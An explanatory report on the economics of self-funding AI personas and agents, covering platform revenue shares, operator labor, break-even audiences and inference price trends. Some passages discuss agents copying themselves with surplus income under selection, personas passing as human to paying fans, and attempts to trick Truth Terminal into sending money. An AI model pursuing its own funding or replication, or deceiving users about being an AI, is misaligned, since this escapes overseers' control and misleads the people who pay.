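In *Day 15*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, another operator reports that an agent earned nothing in 40 runs. Its instructions were to make money legally with no starting budget and no human accounts. Its latest product was a free tool for spotting unusual trading in crypto coins, with voluntary payments. Readers of an earlier post had found the agent's failures entertaining, but their interest evidently didn't turn into payments. The trial was small. At the planned rate of one run every two hours, 40 runs would take less than four days.

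### Agents that stop at zero

Conway's Automaton, released in February 2026, is software for agents that must pay their own running costs. An Automaton stops when its balance reaches zero, so it is a purer test of self-funding than an agent whose sponsor renews its budget every day, at least if nobody tops up the balance.

There don't seem to be any independent figures on how many Automatons cover their costs. The number still running isn't a good substitute, because it depends heavily on how much money they started with. Suppose people start 1,000 agents with $50 each, and each costs $1 a day to run. After 30 days all 1,000 are still running, even if none has earned anything. After 60 days 50 are running, but their owners have topped up 40 of them. Only the other 10 have kept going on outside income, a success rate of 1%.

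A useful count would therefore cover every agent that started in the same week, record where each agent's money came from, and continue past the point when the starting balance would run out. It would also list sales between agents separately, for the same reason as on iLands.

Short deadlines can lead people to underestimate what an agent could earn. The agent that emailed Schneier had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules that forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human. Most new human freelancers would fail to earn $5.25 in a day, so failing to do so is little evidence about what the same agent could earn in a year.

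### What an unknown agent can expect at first

The table compares the four agents that have usable figures. For Yun and Pip, it uses the iLands average of 23 cents a day as an estimate of what each spent.

| Agent | Period | Income | Running cost | Share covered | Main source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun | 26 days | $0 from its listing | about $6 | 0% | none |
| Pip | first 14 days | $70 | about $3 | over 2,000% | attention |
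| Manifund agent | about a month | $1.11 | about $300 | 0.4% | work |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | $1,185 to $2,370 | 2% to 4% | work |

Pip is the only one of these agents that covered its costs and the only one that became famous. Its low running costs also helped a great deal, since $70 would have lasted less than five days at $15 a day. The income figure covers only two days of publicity, and nothing suggests that the payments continued at that rate.

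None of these cases is strong evidence by itself. The figures come from operators, from a platform that benefits when its agents look capable, and from agents whose posts ask readers for money. The Manifund proposal requests $8,000 to continue the study, so its author has a reason to make the result sound interesting, although the main figure is easy to check against the public wallet. The proposal also notes that one agent run by one person can't show whether agents in general are unable to cover their costs or whether this one isn't good enough.

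The cases may also not be typical. Failures make interesting blog posts, and an operator whose agent had found a profitable niche might keep quiet to avoid competition. But people who sell tools for building agents have a strong incentive to publicize successes. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Hardly anyone noticed these agents, apart from Pip after its email spread, so their results are a reasonable guide to a new persona's first months but don't limit what it could earn later. Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers when it began posting, and it received $50,000 the following month. An operator can't plan on a gift like that, so a cautious forecast starts with no income. Six months without income would cost the operator of the always-on agent about $22,800 on Opus 5.5 with caching, or about $680 on Haiku 5.5.

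## Deduct what cannot be spent on computing

Part of what fans spend goes to platforms, payment companies, tax authorities and the people who work on the persona. The platform usually takes its share first.

The vast majority of Twitch streamers get half of the net revenue from subscriptions, according to *A Letter from Twitch President Dan Clancy on Subscription Revenue Shares* (Clancy, 2022). Under Twitch's *An Update to Several Streamer Payout Programs* (2024), a channel that holds 100 "Plus Points" for three months in a row gets 60%, and one with 300 points gets 70%. The cheapest subscription counts for one point. The 70% level was still in force in February 2026 (The Express Tribune, 2026).

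YouTube pays creators 70% of membership revenue and covers the card fees. But YouTube's *Billing and payment info for channel members* explains that the company first deducts sales tax and other fees, which depend on the country and the fan's device.

Patreon, a membership site, keeps 10% of income from pages published after 4 August 2025. It also charges 2.9% plus 30 cents for each card payment (*Creator fees overview*). Apple takes 30% of purchases made in Patreon's iPhone app, which replaces the card fee. OnlyFans keeps 20%, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes terms of service. Fanvue also keeps 20%, but takes only 15% from new creators for the first 30 days after their identity check (*Creator Earnings & Payouts*).

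The table follows $100 that fans spend in twenty payments of $5.

| Platform | Platform's share | Card or app fees | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, standard terms | $50 | – | $50 |
| Twitch, 300 points or more | $30 | – | $70 |
| YouTube, on the web | $30 | – | $70 |
| Patreon, on the web | $10 | $8.90 | $81.10 |
| Patreon, in the iPhone app | $10 | $30 | $60 |
| OnlyFans or Fanvue | $20 | – | $80 |

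The Twitch and YouTube figures are upper limits because both companies split what is left after certain deductions. A 20% sales tax included in the price would reduce the $70 from YouTube to about $58, while a 30% app store fee would reduce the $70 to $49. On Patreon, card fees also depend on the size of each payment. A single payment of $100 would cost $3.20 in fees instead of $8.90.

The earlier estimate of $18,750 from Neuro-sama's 7,500 subscriptions in an ordinary month assumed $2.50 per subscription. A channel that size may well qualify for the 70% level, which would raise the figure to about $26,200.

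The platform's share also covers video delivery, which the operator would otherwise have to buy. Clancy calculated that sending 200 hours of live video a month to 100 viewers would cost over $1,000 at Amazon's published prices, or about 5 cents per viewer per hour. At that rate, the daily streamer would owe $1,200 a month for 100 viewers, nearly three times its inference bill on Opus 5.5 with caching. Clancy was defending the 50% split, and Twitch probably pays less than the list price because Amazon owns it. Still, the cost of delivering video grows with the audience, unlike the streamer's inference bill.

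### Receipts that never reach the operator

According to *Monetization for All* (Minton, 2026), any Twitch streamer can now sell subscriptions, but Twitch pays only Affiliates and Partners, and only once they have $50. Affiliate status takes only 25 followers and four hours of streaming, with an average of at least three viewers on four different days.

A persona with 1,000 followers might earn $2.50 to $19 a month from subscriptions, so it would take three to 20 months to reach the $50 needed for its first payout. Twitch also lets some streamers spend their balance on Bits and gift subscriptions, which can't pay a model provider's invoice.

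Operators can also lose money after a fan has paid. YouTube deducts the creator's share of any refund from the creator's account. If YouTube ends a channel's membership program because the channel broke its rules, it refunds every active member's last payment, so the operator loses up to a month of past membership income as well as all future membership income.

Fanvue also deducts disputed payments. Under its *Creator Terms & Conditions*, an account whose dispute rate passes 1.5% over 30 days may have to pay $50 for each further dispute. With 200 payments of $9.90 in a month, four disputes would pass the limit, and each $50 charge would take the operator's income from more than six payments. This matters most for a persona that passes as human, because a buyer who learns it is an AI has an obvious reason to dispute the payment.

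### One subscription and one tip

Suppose the daily streamer has 400 subscribers on Twitch at $4.99 a month. Its computing costs $600 a month, or $2.50 for each hour on air: $430 for inference on Opus 5.5 with caching, $72 for a voice at one cent a minute, and $98 for a rented machine to draw the avatar. The operator also spends $100 a month on new artwork and songs, or 25 cents per subscriber.

On the standard split, one subscription brings in $2.50. Deducting 25 cents for artwork and songs leaves $2.25 for computing, enough for 54 minutes on air. Once the channel reaches the 70% level, the same subscription brings in $3.49 and pays for about 78 minutes.

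YouTube pays the operator 70% of tips, the same share as for memberships, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A $10 tip on a YouTube stream therefore brings in $7, enough for 2.8 hours of computing. If the fan tips through an app store that takes 30% first, the operator receives $4.90. On Fanvue, a $10 tip would bring in $8.

Income tax may not reduce these amounts, since a business normally pays it on profit, after deducting costs such as computing. If the whole $7 goes on computing, there is no profit to tax. But if the tax authority treats the persona as a hobby and disallows its costs, a 25% tax would take $1.75 and leave $5.25. The operator has to keep records of these costs. *OnlyFans in 2026*, Creator Grow Labs' guide for creators, warns that US creators owe self-employment tax and must track their own expenses.

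Coins can create a tax bill before they bring in any cash to pay it. In the United States, someone who receives coins as income owes tax based on what the coins were worth on the day they arrived. If the coins were worth $100,000 that day and the tax rate is 25%, the operator owes $25,000, even if the coins later sell for only $10,000.

### What the operator's time costs

Paying someone to run the same streamer changes its finances greatly. The table is based on the 70% level on Twitch and an operator who works 20 hours a week at $25 an hour.

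| Per month | Unpaid operator | Paid part-time operator |
|---|---|---|
| Fans pay | $1,996 | $1,996 |
| Twitch's share | −$599 | −$599 |
| Artwork and songs | −$100 | −$100 |
| Operator's pay | $0 | −$2,167 |
| Left for computing | $1,297 | −$870 |
| Computing bill | −$600 | −$600 |
| Balance before tax | $697 | −$1,470 |

With a paid operator, the persona would lose money even if its computing were free. Switching inference to Haiku 5.5 would save $417 a month, enough to pay for about 17 hours of the operator's time. For a persona of this size, the number of operator hours affects the budget more than the choice of model does.

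If the operator is unpaid, $30 of every $100 from fans goes to Twitch, $5 to artwork and songs, and $30 to computing, which leaves $35. An operator who kept that surplus as pay would earn about $8 an hour before tax. The pay and the profit would then be the same money, so an estimate should deduct tax on it only once.

Some personas may need less than twenty hours of work a week. Sacra's *Fanvue Leading Synthetic Creator Marketplace*, a note from an investment research firm, argues that one operator can run an always-on persona in far less time than a human creator's business needs. That is plausible for a persona that sells pictures and automated messages, but the work could still amount to a part-time job.

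Some platforms also require human labor. Fansly, another subscription site, doesn't let AI systems interact with users without human oversight, according to Sacra's *AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention*. If an operator spent one minute a day checking each fan's messages, 100 fans would take 50 hours a month. That would cost $1,250 at $25 an hour, compared with about $550 for those fans' inference on Opus 5.5 with caching.

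### How far the audience pays for the humans

Vedal develops Neuro-sama and talks with the character on air, and other streamers appear as guests. There seems to be no public account of whom he pays or how much, and his figure of $1,000 to $7,000 a month for development and running costs may not include wages. Even if all $7,000 went on labor, it would cover 280 hours a month at $25 an hour, or about one and a half full-time jobs, so the figure can't include ordinary wages for Vedal and several collaborators.

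Neuro-sama can probably afford some wages. After $7,000 in costs, an ordinary month's subscriptions would leave between $11,750 and $19,200 before tax, depending on Twitch's share.

Ye and colleagues' survey suggests that fans value the developers' work and the collaborations. But they also found that most paid messages tried to steer the broadcast, so the fans who sent them were probably paying for a response from the character. A fan can want both, and no one has separated their effects on income. Comparing income from ordinary streams with and without Vedal on air could help do this.

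If fans pay partly to watch a developer argue with his creation, an operator who stops taking part to cut costs will also lose income.

Truth Terminal also depends on less visible human work, because Ayrey chooses among several possible responses before the bot posts. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker quotes Fabian Stelzer, the founder of a platform for building AI agents, who compared the interest in the bot to an audience wanting to suspend its disbelief. On that view, people enjoy the idea of an independent AI, and part of Ayrey's job is to keep the performance good enough to sustain that idea.

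### Who controls Truth Terminal's money

Truth Terminal can use a program to open applications, browse the web and read its social media feed, but it can't post without Ayrey. He told Walker that full autonomy would be easy to set up but "irresponsible". If a reply looks harmful, he asks for more options, though he says he tries to pick the one that best represents the bot's intent. Before the bot endorsed GOAT, he asked it several times whether it supported or condemned the coin, checked that its answers agreed and then approved the post.

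Ayrey has the same control over payments. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, but Lazar considered this pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey.

By late October 2024, Ayrey also had a chief technology officer and a head of security working on the project. Even at $25 an hour, two full-time employees would cost about $8,700 a month, roughly eight times the rent of a 96 GB card that could run the bot's model. Labor was part of the plan from the beginning, since the bot's request to Andreessen included a "stipend" for Ayrey.

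Ayrey also runs a research lab, Upward Spiral, funded by two venture capital firms and an independent investor. That money belongs to the lab and isn't income for the persona. But if lab employees maintain the bot, the investors are covering some of its costs, and an estimate based only on the bot's wallet would miss that subsidy.

In early 2025, Ayrey set up the Truth Collective. He intends it to be a nonprofit that owns the bot's wallets and intellectual property until the law allows AIs to own property. A nonprofit could make it harder for him to spend the money on something else, depending on its rules and board members. It wouldn't give the bot control, because people would still run the nonprofit.

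### Why the money belongs to somebody else

A program isn't a legal person, so it can't own money, sign a contract or owe tax. Lazar notes that an AI agent is legally software that somebody operates. He also doubts the US tax authorities would be impressed by Ayrey's earlier plan to give the bot legal authority over its wallet.

Money received in a persona's name therefore belongs to its operator or to an organization such as a foundation. A fan who tips "for the persona's computer" usually can't insist that the money be spent on it unless the operator has made a specific promise. If the operator goes bankrupt, creditors may be able to claim the money. Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, told Walker that Truth Terminal shows how people will soon use such tools to get others to send money to the tools' owners.

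Fans may not have a contract to pay the operator. Under Fanvue's *Standard Contract Between Fan and Creator*, fans pay Fanvue for a license to view content, and Fanvue then calculates what it owes the creator. The persona isn't a party to either payment.

OnlyFans told Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, that it checks a British creator's identity before opening the account. To be paid, the creator must use a legal name that matches the identity document and supply a tax form and verified bank details, according to Creator Grow Labs. ConductAtlas reports that OnlyFans holds creators solely liable for what they upload and can close any account with 30 days' notice.

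These checks also limit which personas can earn. Sacra reports that OnlyFans requires AI-generated content to resemble the verified human creator, so an entirely invented woman would break its rules even if a real person had registered the account. The platform could close such an account at any time, which makes the two stories about AI-generated models on OnlyFans less useful as forecasts. Fanvue accepts invented characters, but it still pays a person whose identity it has checked.

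In August 2026, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and banking, reported an email from a sender that claimed to be an AI agent and had found it hard to get paid. Nobody has verified that an agent wrote it, but the difficulty is real because an agent without an operator has no legal name to put on a payout form.

### Two ways to interpret human control

On one interpretation, in line with the strict reading of Level 1, a persona under human control doesn't fund itself. If Ayrey walked away, Truth Terminal's income and spending would both stop. On this view, the persona's income is really that of a human business that uses a language model.

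The other interpretation is that a persona can pay its own costs through a willing operator. People say that a company pays its own bills, even though a person has to sign the checks. Likewise, if fans pay because of the character, and the operator spends enough of that money to keep it running, the character's popularity is funding its computing.

The comparison with a company is limited because a company owns its money and its directors have legal duties toward it. An operator has no such duty to a persona and can close a profitable one simply because they lose interest. A foundation with a binding purpose would make the comparison closer.

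The second interpretation is good enough for a question about costs if the estimate includes the operator's time, but it doesn't show that the persona is independent. In the example with 400 subscribers, fans pay more than twice the $600 computing bill, but the streamer stays on air only because someone is willing to work for about $8 an hour.

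## Find the audience at which income covers cost

A persona breaks even when its monthly income from followers is at least as large as its monthly cost:

N × p × a ≥ F + N × q × v

*N* is the number of followers, and *p* is the share of them who pay. *a* is the monthly income from each payer, in dollars, after the platform takes its cut. *F* is the fixed cost, which doesn't change with the size of the audience. If the persona also chats with followers privately, *q* is the share of followers it chats with, and *v* is the monthly cost of replying to each of them.

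Without private chat, a persona needs F ÷ a payers, or F ÷ (p × a) followers, to cover its costs. The table applies this to the three example personas, using their inference bills on Opus 5.5 and $2.50 per payer.

| Persona | Monthly bill | Payers needed | Followers if 1% pay | Followers if 0.1% pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting account | $75 | 30 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Daily streamer, 90% cached | $430 | 172 | 17,200 | 172,000 |
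| Daily streamer, no caching | $1,960 | 784 | 78,400 | 784,000 |
| Always-on agent, 90% cached | $3,800 | 1,520 | 152,000 | 1.5 million |
| Always-on agent, no caching | $18,100 | 7,240 | 724,000 | 7.2 million |

A hobbyist with a modest following could plausibly find 30 paying supporters. The always-on agent without caching would need nearly 7,500, the number of subscriptions Neuro-sama's channel had in an ordinary month.

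With a cheaper model, these audiences can be much smaller. On Haiku 5.5 with caching, the always-on agent needs 46 payers, the streamer needs six, and the posting account needs one.

Some income, such as a sponsor's fixed monthly fee, doesn't depend on the number of followers. An analyst can subtract it from F before dividing. A $200 monthly sponsorship would cut the number of payers the cached streamer needs from 172 to 92.

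### Change the assumptions and add a wage

Doubling either the paying share or the payment halves the audience needed. The paying share usually deserves more attention because it varies more and is harder to observe. Its cautious range for ordinary personas ran from 0.1% to 0.75%. Operators can look up the net payment on the platform's pages.

The next table uses the streamer's full monthly costs: $600 for computing, including its voice and avatar, and $100 for artwork and songs. A paid operator working 20 hours a week at $25 an hour adds $2,167. The $7.92 payment is a $9.90 subscription minus the site's 20% cut.

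| Paying share | Net payment | Followers needed, unpaid operator | Followers needed, paid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.50 | 280,000 | 1.15 million |
| 0.1% | $7.92 | 88,400 | 362,000 |
| 0.75% | $2.50 | 37,300 | 153,000 |
| 0.75% | $7.92 | 11,800 | 48,300 |

The largest figure is nearly a hundred times the smallest, even though the persona and its computing bill are the same in every row. An analyst therefore learns very little from a claim that "a streamer needs 50,000 followers to break even" without knowing its assumptions.

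Paying the operator roughly quadruples the audience needed. At $25 an hour, each paid hour of work per week costs $108 a month, which takes another 43 payers to cover. Fewer payers than that would cover the posting account's whole inference bill.

Larger Twitch channels keep a bigger share of each subscription, so the net payment also depends on the number of subscribers. At $2.50 per subscriber, the streamer with an unpaid operator needs 280 subscribers to cover its costs. A channel of that size should reach the 60% level, where it receives $2.99 per subscriber and needs only 234. With a paid operator, the channel would be large enough for the 70% share and would need about 820 subscribers instead of 1,147.

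### Allow for bad months and cancellations

A persona whose average income exactly equals its bill will fall short in about half of all months. Suppose each follower decides independently every month whether to pay. The number of payers then varies from its average by about the square root of that average. To cover the bill in 95% of months, the average m must satisfy:

m − 1.645 × √m ≥ payers needed

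The posting account needs an average of about 41 payers for a 95% chance of having at least 30, a safety margin of 35%. The cached always-on agent needs an average of about 1,590 for the same chance of having at least 1,520, a margin of only 4%.

Real audiences are less predictable than this. If three fans each buy ten gift subscriptions for the posting account, it loses a third of that income when one of them leaves.

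Subscribers also cancel. If a share c of payers leaves every month and g new ones join, the number of payers eventually settles at g ÷ c. At an assumed cancellation rate of 10%, a streamer that needs 280 payers has to find 28 new ones every month to stay at 280. If 1% of new followers pay, it needs 2,800 new followers a month.

This is why a burst of publicity can make a persona look self-funding when it isn't. Suppose the streamer gains 500 payers when a clip goes viral and afterwards attracts ten a month. After t months it has 100 + 400 × 0.9ᵗ payers. It covers its costs for seven months, but in the eighth the number of payers falls below the 280 it needs and continues to decline towards 100.

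### When a larger audience doesn't help

Private chat changes the calculation, because each follower can now cost money as well as bring it in. Moving the chat term to the other side gives:

N × (p × a − q × v) ≥ F

If the part in brackets is negative, the persona can't break even at any size. Suppose 1% of followers pay $2.50 a month and 5% chat privately, each costing $0.60 a month. The average follower then brings in 2.5 cents a month and costs 3 cents. With 10,000 followers, the persona loses $50 a month on top of its fixed cost, and with 100,000 it loses $500.

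The $0.60 figure is an illustration. A fan who sends 20 messages a day in one sitting costs about $5.50 a month on Opus 5.5 with caching, so the same 5% would cost 27.5 cents per follower. On Haiku 5.5 a fan costs about 16 cents, or 0.8 cents per follower, which leaves 1.7 cents per follower towards the fixed cost.

A streamer with a $430 fixed bill would then need about 25,300 followers, compared with 17,200 if it offered no private chat. Free chat may still be worthwhile if it persuades more people to subscribe, but it would have to raise the paying share from 1% to 1.32% to cover its cost.

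Limiting the chat to subscribers removes the cost of serving other followers, but the operator still loses $3 a month on each subscriber who costs $5.50 and pays $2.50. A limit of six messages a day, all in one sitting, would lower the monthly cost per subscriber on Opus 5.5 to about $2.38. That leaves 12 cents per subscriber, so the operator would need almost 3,600 subscribers to cover a fixed cost of $430.

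### How long a reserve lasts

A persona that earns less than it costs can keep running on savings for a time:

runway = reserve ÷ (monthly cost − monthly income)

The table uses a reserve of $50,000, the size of the gift Truth Terminal received. The last column gives the endowment, a reserve large enough to pay the bill from investment returns alone, assuming a 4% annual return after inflation and a constant bill.

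| Persona on Opus 5.5 | Runway with no income | Runway if income covers half the bill | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting account | 55 years | 111 years | $22,500 |
| Daily streamer, 90% cached | 9.7 years | 19 years | $129,000 |
| Daily streamer, no caching | 25 months | 51 months | $588,000 |
| Always-on agent, 90% cached | 13 months | 26 months | $1.14 million |
| Always-on agent, no caching | 2.8 months | 5.5 months | $5.43 million |

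A single gift of $50,000 could therefore fund the posting account indefinitely, with more than half left over. The same gift would run the uncached always-on agent for less than three months. The endowment needed for the cached agent rises to $1.52 million at a 3% return and falls to $912,000 at 5%. Poor returns in the first few years could also exhaust a fund that would have been large enough with average returns. Employing the streamer's part-time operator indefinitely would take another $650,000.

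The runway formula becomes unreliable near break-even. If the cached agent costs $3,800 a month and earns $3,700, a $50,000 reserve lasts over 41 years. If its costs turn out to be 10% higher, the same reserve lasts less than nine years.

An error of that size is quite likely for an agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that token use varied widely between tasks and between runs, and that using more tokens didn't lead to more success. A month's average will vary less than a single run, but an agent's bill could change permanently if it starts doing a different kind of work.

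The agent's running cost also depends on its model and design. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that work with data and found that a task cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents on GLM, a much cheaper model. Coordinating several agents on a task multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. Compacting the agent's memory raised the cost per task by 20% to 80%, though it might be expected to save tokens. The always-on agent would need between 2,600 and 6,100 payers instead of 1,520 if coordination had the same effect on its cost.

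### The argument from falling prices

Many people expect self-funding to become common because AI is getting cheaper. A persona that earns $1,000 a month and costs $3,800 can't pay for itself today, but if its costs fell by three quarters, to $950, it could do so with the same audience. Better models might also raise its income by making it more entertaining or more capable of paid work.

A stronger version of the argument adds selection. Agents that can't cover their costs stop running, while the rest continue and use their surplus to start copies. The copies inherit whatever methods worked, and some improve on them. Over time, a growing share of the agents still running would cover their own costs. But this selection can begin only after some agents earn more than they spend, so the argument still depends on costs falling far enough or income rising.

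The strongest evidence that AI is getting cheaper comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

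The price falls fastest just after models first reach a given score, at 66% a quarter. Two years later the rate slows to 32% a quarter, which is still a 4.7-fold fall each year. The estimate is most reliable for recent years, because *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the trend from 2023 and the evidence for earlier years is coarser.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference is a lasting economic burden because, unlike training, it has to be paid for again with every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. A persona's model bill is entirely for inference, so if the reply is right, running a persona of fixed quality should get much cheaper.

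Falling costs would also help personas that sell work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled the length of the longest tasks AI can complete at least half the time within a cost limit. It set limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of what a person would cost, and found that tighter limits barely slowed the growth in task length.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Cheaper tokens don't guarantee a smaller bill, because newer models may use more of them. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task takes a hundred times as many, the task costs ten times as much.

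*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by counting the tokens that models actually used on each benchmark. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the strongest group of models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest. A persona that already runs on a small, cheap model may therefore benefit less from falling prices.

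Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. An operator who always uses the best model could therefore pay more each year, even as the cost of last year's performance falls sharply. This applies more to an agent solving hard problems than to a streamer that keeps writing 100-token replies. The streamer's bill depends mostly on list prices, and Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20% less than its predecessor.

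The evidence is weakest for long, multi-step work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold annual fall, but from only 13 data points. Their 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how list prices across the whole market change after adjusting for capability. Zhu's main estimate is that the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline happened in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

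Zhu couldn't establish whether the adjusted price per completed task fell, and withdrew an earlier result on that question. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some score, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure. Whether cost per task falls more slowly than cost per token remains open.

The gap between 40% and 13-fold is hard to explain. Little of it arises because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach each score while Zhu's main index covers the whole market. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell by only about 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, and Roodman and Bye price an answered question while Zhu prices a token. An operator who never switches models should save much less than either study suggests, because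 the listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

Switching models is harder for a persona than for most software, because the model supplies the persona's humor and way of speaking. Fans may notice a change, and an operator might reasonably pay more to keep the same model.

The table applies each trend for one year to the cached always-on agent, which starts at $3,800 a month and 1,520 payers.

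| What happens over the year | Monthly bill | Payers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, price falls 7% | $3,530 | 1,410 |
| Bill follows Zhu's 40% fall | $2,280 | 910 |
| Cost of fixed performance falls fivefold | $760 | 304 |
| Cost of fixed performance falls 13-fold | $292 | 117 |
| Cost of the best performance rises threefold | $11,400 | 4,560 |

Falling prices also reduce the endowment needed. If the bill falls at a steady rate, the endowment must equal the first year's cost divided by the sum of the return and the rate of decline. A 40% annual fall corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.51, so the cached agent would need about $83,000 ($45,600 ÷ (0.04 + 0.51)) instead of $1.14 million. This assumes prices keep falling at that rate forever, and Zhu warns against using these figures as a forecast.

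Cheaper inference may not reduce what an agent costs to run. Qu and colleagues point out that inference is getting cheaper while agent software is using more tokens. They mention the model MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, an agent running around the clock would cost $720 a month and need 288 payers. An operator who switched to it from a more expensive model could keep the savings, or spend them on longer memories and more frequent steps until the bill was as large as before.

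Cheaper inference saves little for a persona with a paid operator. If the streamer's inference were free, its total cost would fall by only 15%, and it would still need about 700 subscribers to break even on Twitch's 70% revenue share.

### Cheaper personas compete for the same audience

Lower costs help every operator, including newcomers. If total spending on personas grows more slowly than the number of personas, the average persona earns less.

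Companion apps, which let people chat with invented characters, offer a rough comparison. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in 120m in 2025* (2025) reports figures from the research firm Appfigures, which counted 337 such apps with revenue in August 2025, including 128 launched that year. Together they took in $82 million in the first half of the year.

The top 10% of the apps earned 89% of the money, according to Business Ghana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), which uses the same firm's data. If that split held for the first half of 2025, the top 34 apps averaged about $360,000 a month and the other 303 averaged about $5,000. These averages are before app store fees and exclude apps that earned nothing. An app can host thousands of characters, so the average for a single character would probably be much lower.

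However, spending in the first half of 2025 was 64% higher than a year earlier. The 128 new apps had increased the number of earning apps by about 61%, so spending per app had hardly changed. This comparison is imprecise because it leaves out apps that had closed and the two growth rates cover different periods. Still, it suggests that the new apps were not reducing older apps' income or raising the typical app's.

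Competition could cancel the benefit of cheaper computing if a few personas take most of the income. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 personas share $1 million a month, each costs $1,000 a month to run, and the top tenth earns 89% of the money. The top 100 would average $8,900 each, well above their costs, while the other 900 would average $122, far below theirs.

If the cost falls to $100 and there are still 1,000 personas, the lower group's $122 covers it, and self-funding becomes normal. But if the low cost attracts newcomers until there are 10,000 personas, the top 1,000 average $890 and the other 9,000 average $12. Ten times as many personas can fund themselves, but they are still about a tenth of the total.

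The disagreement is therefore largely about how many new personas appear when costs fall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Nobody expects the hours people spend watching streams to grow at that rate. Many hobbyists also run personas without expecting a profit, so low earnings may not drive them out.

Some of the new agents might do paid work instead, since businesses can use more agents than fans have time to watch. But demand for that work may also be limited. In an October 2026 article, Epoch AI argued that the computing capacity under construction could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them.

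Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that AI services will struggle to keep steady revenue if customers can always expect something better and cheaper within weeks or months. Fans of an established character may be more loyal than these customers, because a rival can't easily copy the character's history and community.

### What each side would predict

If the price of computing is the main obstacle, the share of personas that fund themselves should rise as computing gets cheaper. A researcher could test this by taking every persona launched in a particular month and counting how many covered their bills from outside income over the next year. The share should be higher for personas launched in 2027 than for those launched in 2026. It could rise even if typical incomes fell, as long as costs fell faster.

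If attention is the main obstacle, the number of self-funding personas should grow while their share of all personas stays roughly the same. Median income should fall as more personas appear, and the top tenth should still receive most of the money. If operators spend their savings on more activity, monthly bills should fall much less than the price of reaching a given benchmark score.

On Haiku 5.5, a single $2.50 subscriber covers the posting account's inference, so if computing costs were the main obstacle, most accounts of this kind should already be paying for themselves. There is no good count of how many do, and the nearest evidence comes from iLands, where an agent cost about 23 cents a day to run and, on a generous estimate, earned less than 5 cents a day. Agents that earned nothing could not have covered their costs even if those costs were 90% lower. But the platform was only two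 months old, and some agents might have found customers with more time.

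## Check whether a surplus could pay for training or model weights

An operator who says that a persona is saving up for "its own model" could have four very different purchases in mind:

- downloading open weights, which usually costs nothing;
- fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new text, which costs anything from a few cents to a few thousand dollars;
- pretraining, or training a new model from scratch on trillions of tokens, which costs millions of dollars for a medium-sized model and hundreds of millions for one of the largest;
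- obtaining the weights of a closed frontier model, which have no list price because they aren't on general sale.

### Open weights and closed weights

If the weights are free to download, the cost is the machine that runs the model. Renting enough GPUs to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost at least $51,700 a month, while a 70-billion-parameter model fits on a card that rents for about $1,060 a month.

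Open weights also come with a license. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model released under an Apache License, which lets anyone modify it and use it commercially. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 has more conditions. Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Llama", and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it came out need separate permission. No persona is near that limit, but the label would be a problem for one that passes as human. Terms can change between versions, so operators should read the license for the version they download.

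Some arrangements come close to a sale of closed weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, explains that a vendor may run a dedicated copy of a model for one customer, or license a proprietary base model for the customer to fine-tune in its own secure environment. These customers get more privacy and a model that doesn't change unexpectedly. But the vendor has to agree to the contract, and a persona's operator has much less to offer a vendor than a government does.

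A frontier developer has a strong reason to refuse to sell its model weights outright, since the buyer could resell access without recovering the cost of research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which covers serving customers as well as research, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A persona that earned $400,000 every month would need about 2,000 years to earn that much. Money alone therefore isn't enough to obtain frontier weights, and whether they could be stolen depends on security rather than income. But some companies with closed models also release open-weight ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

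### How to estimate the cost of training

The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations training needs per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much calculation, or four more operations. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so only those count.

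The cost of renting GPUs for the run is then:

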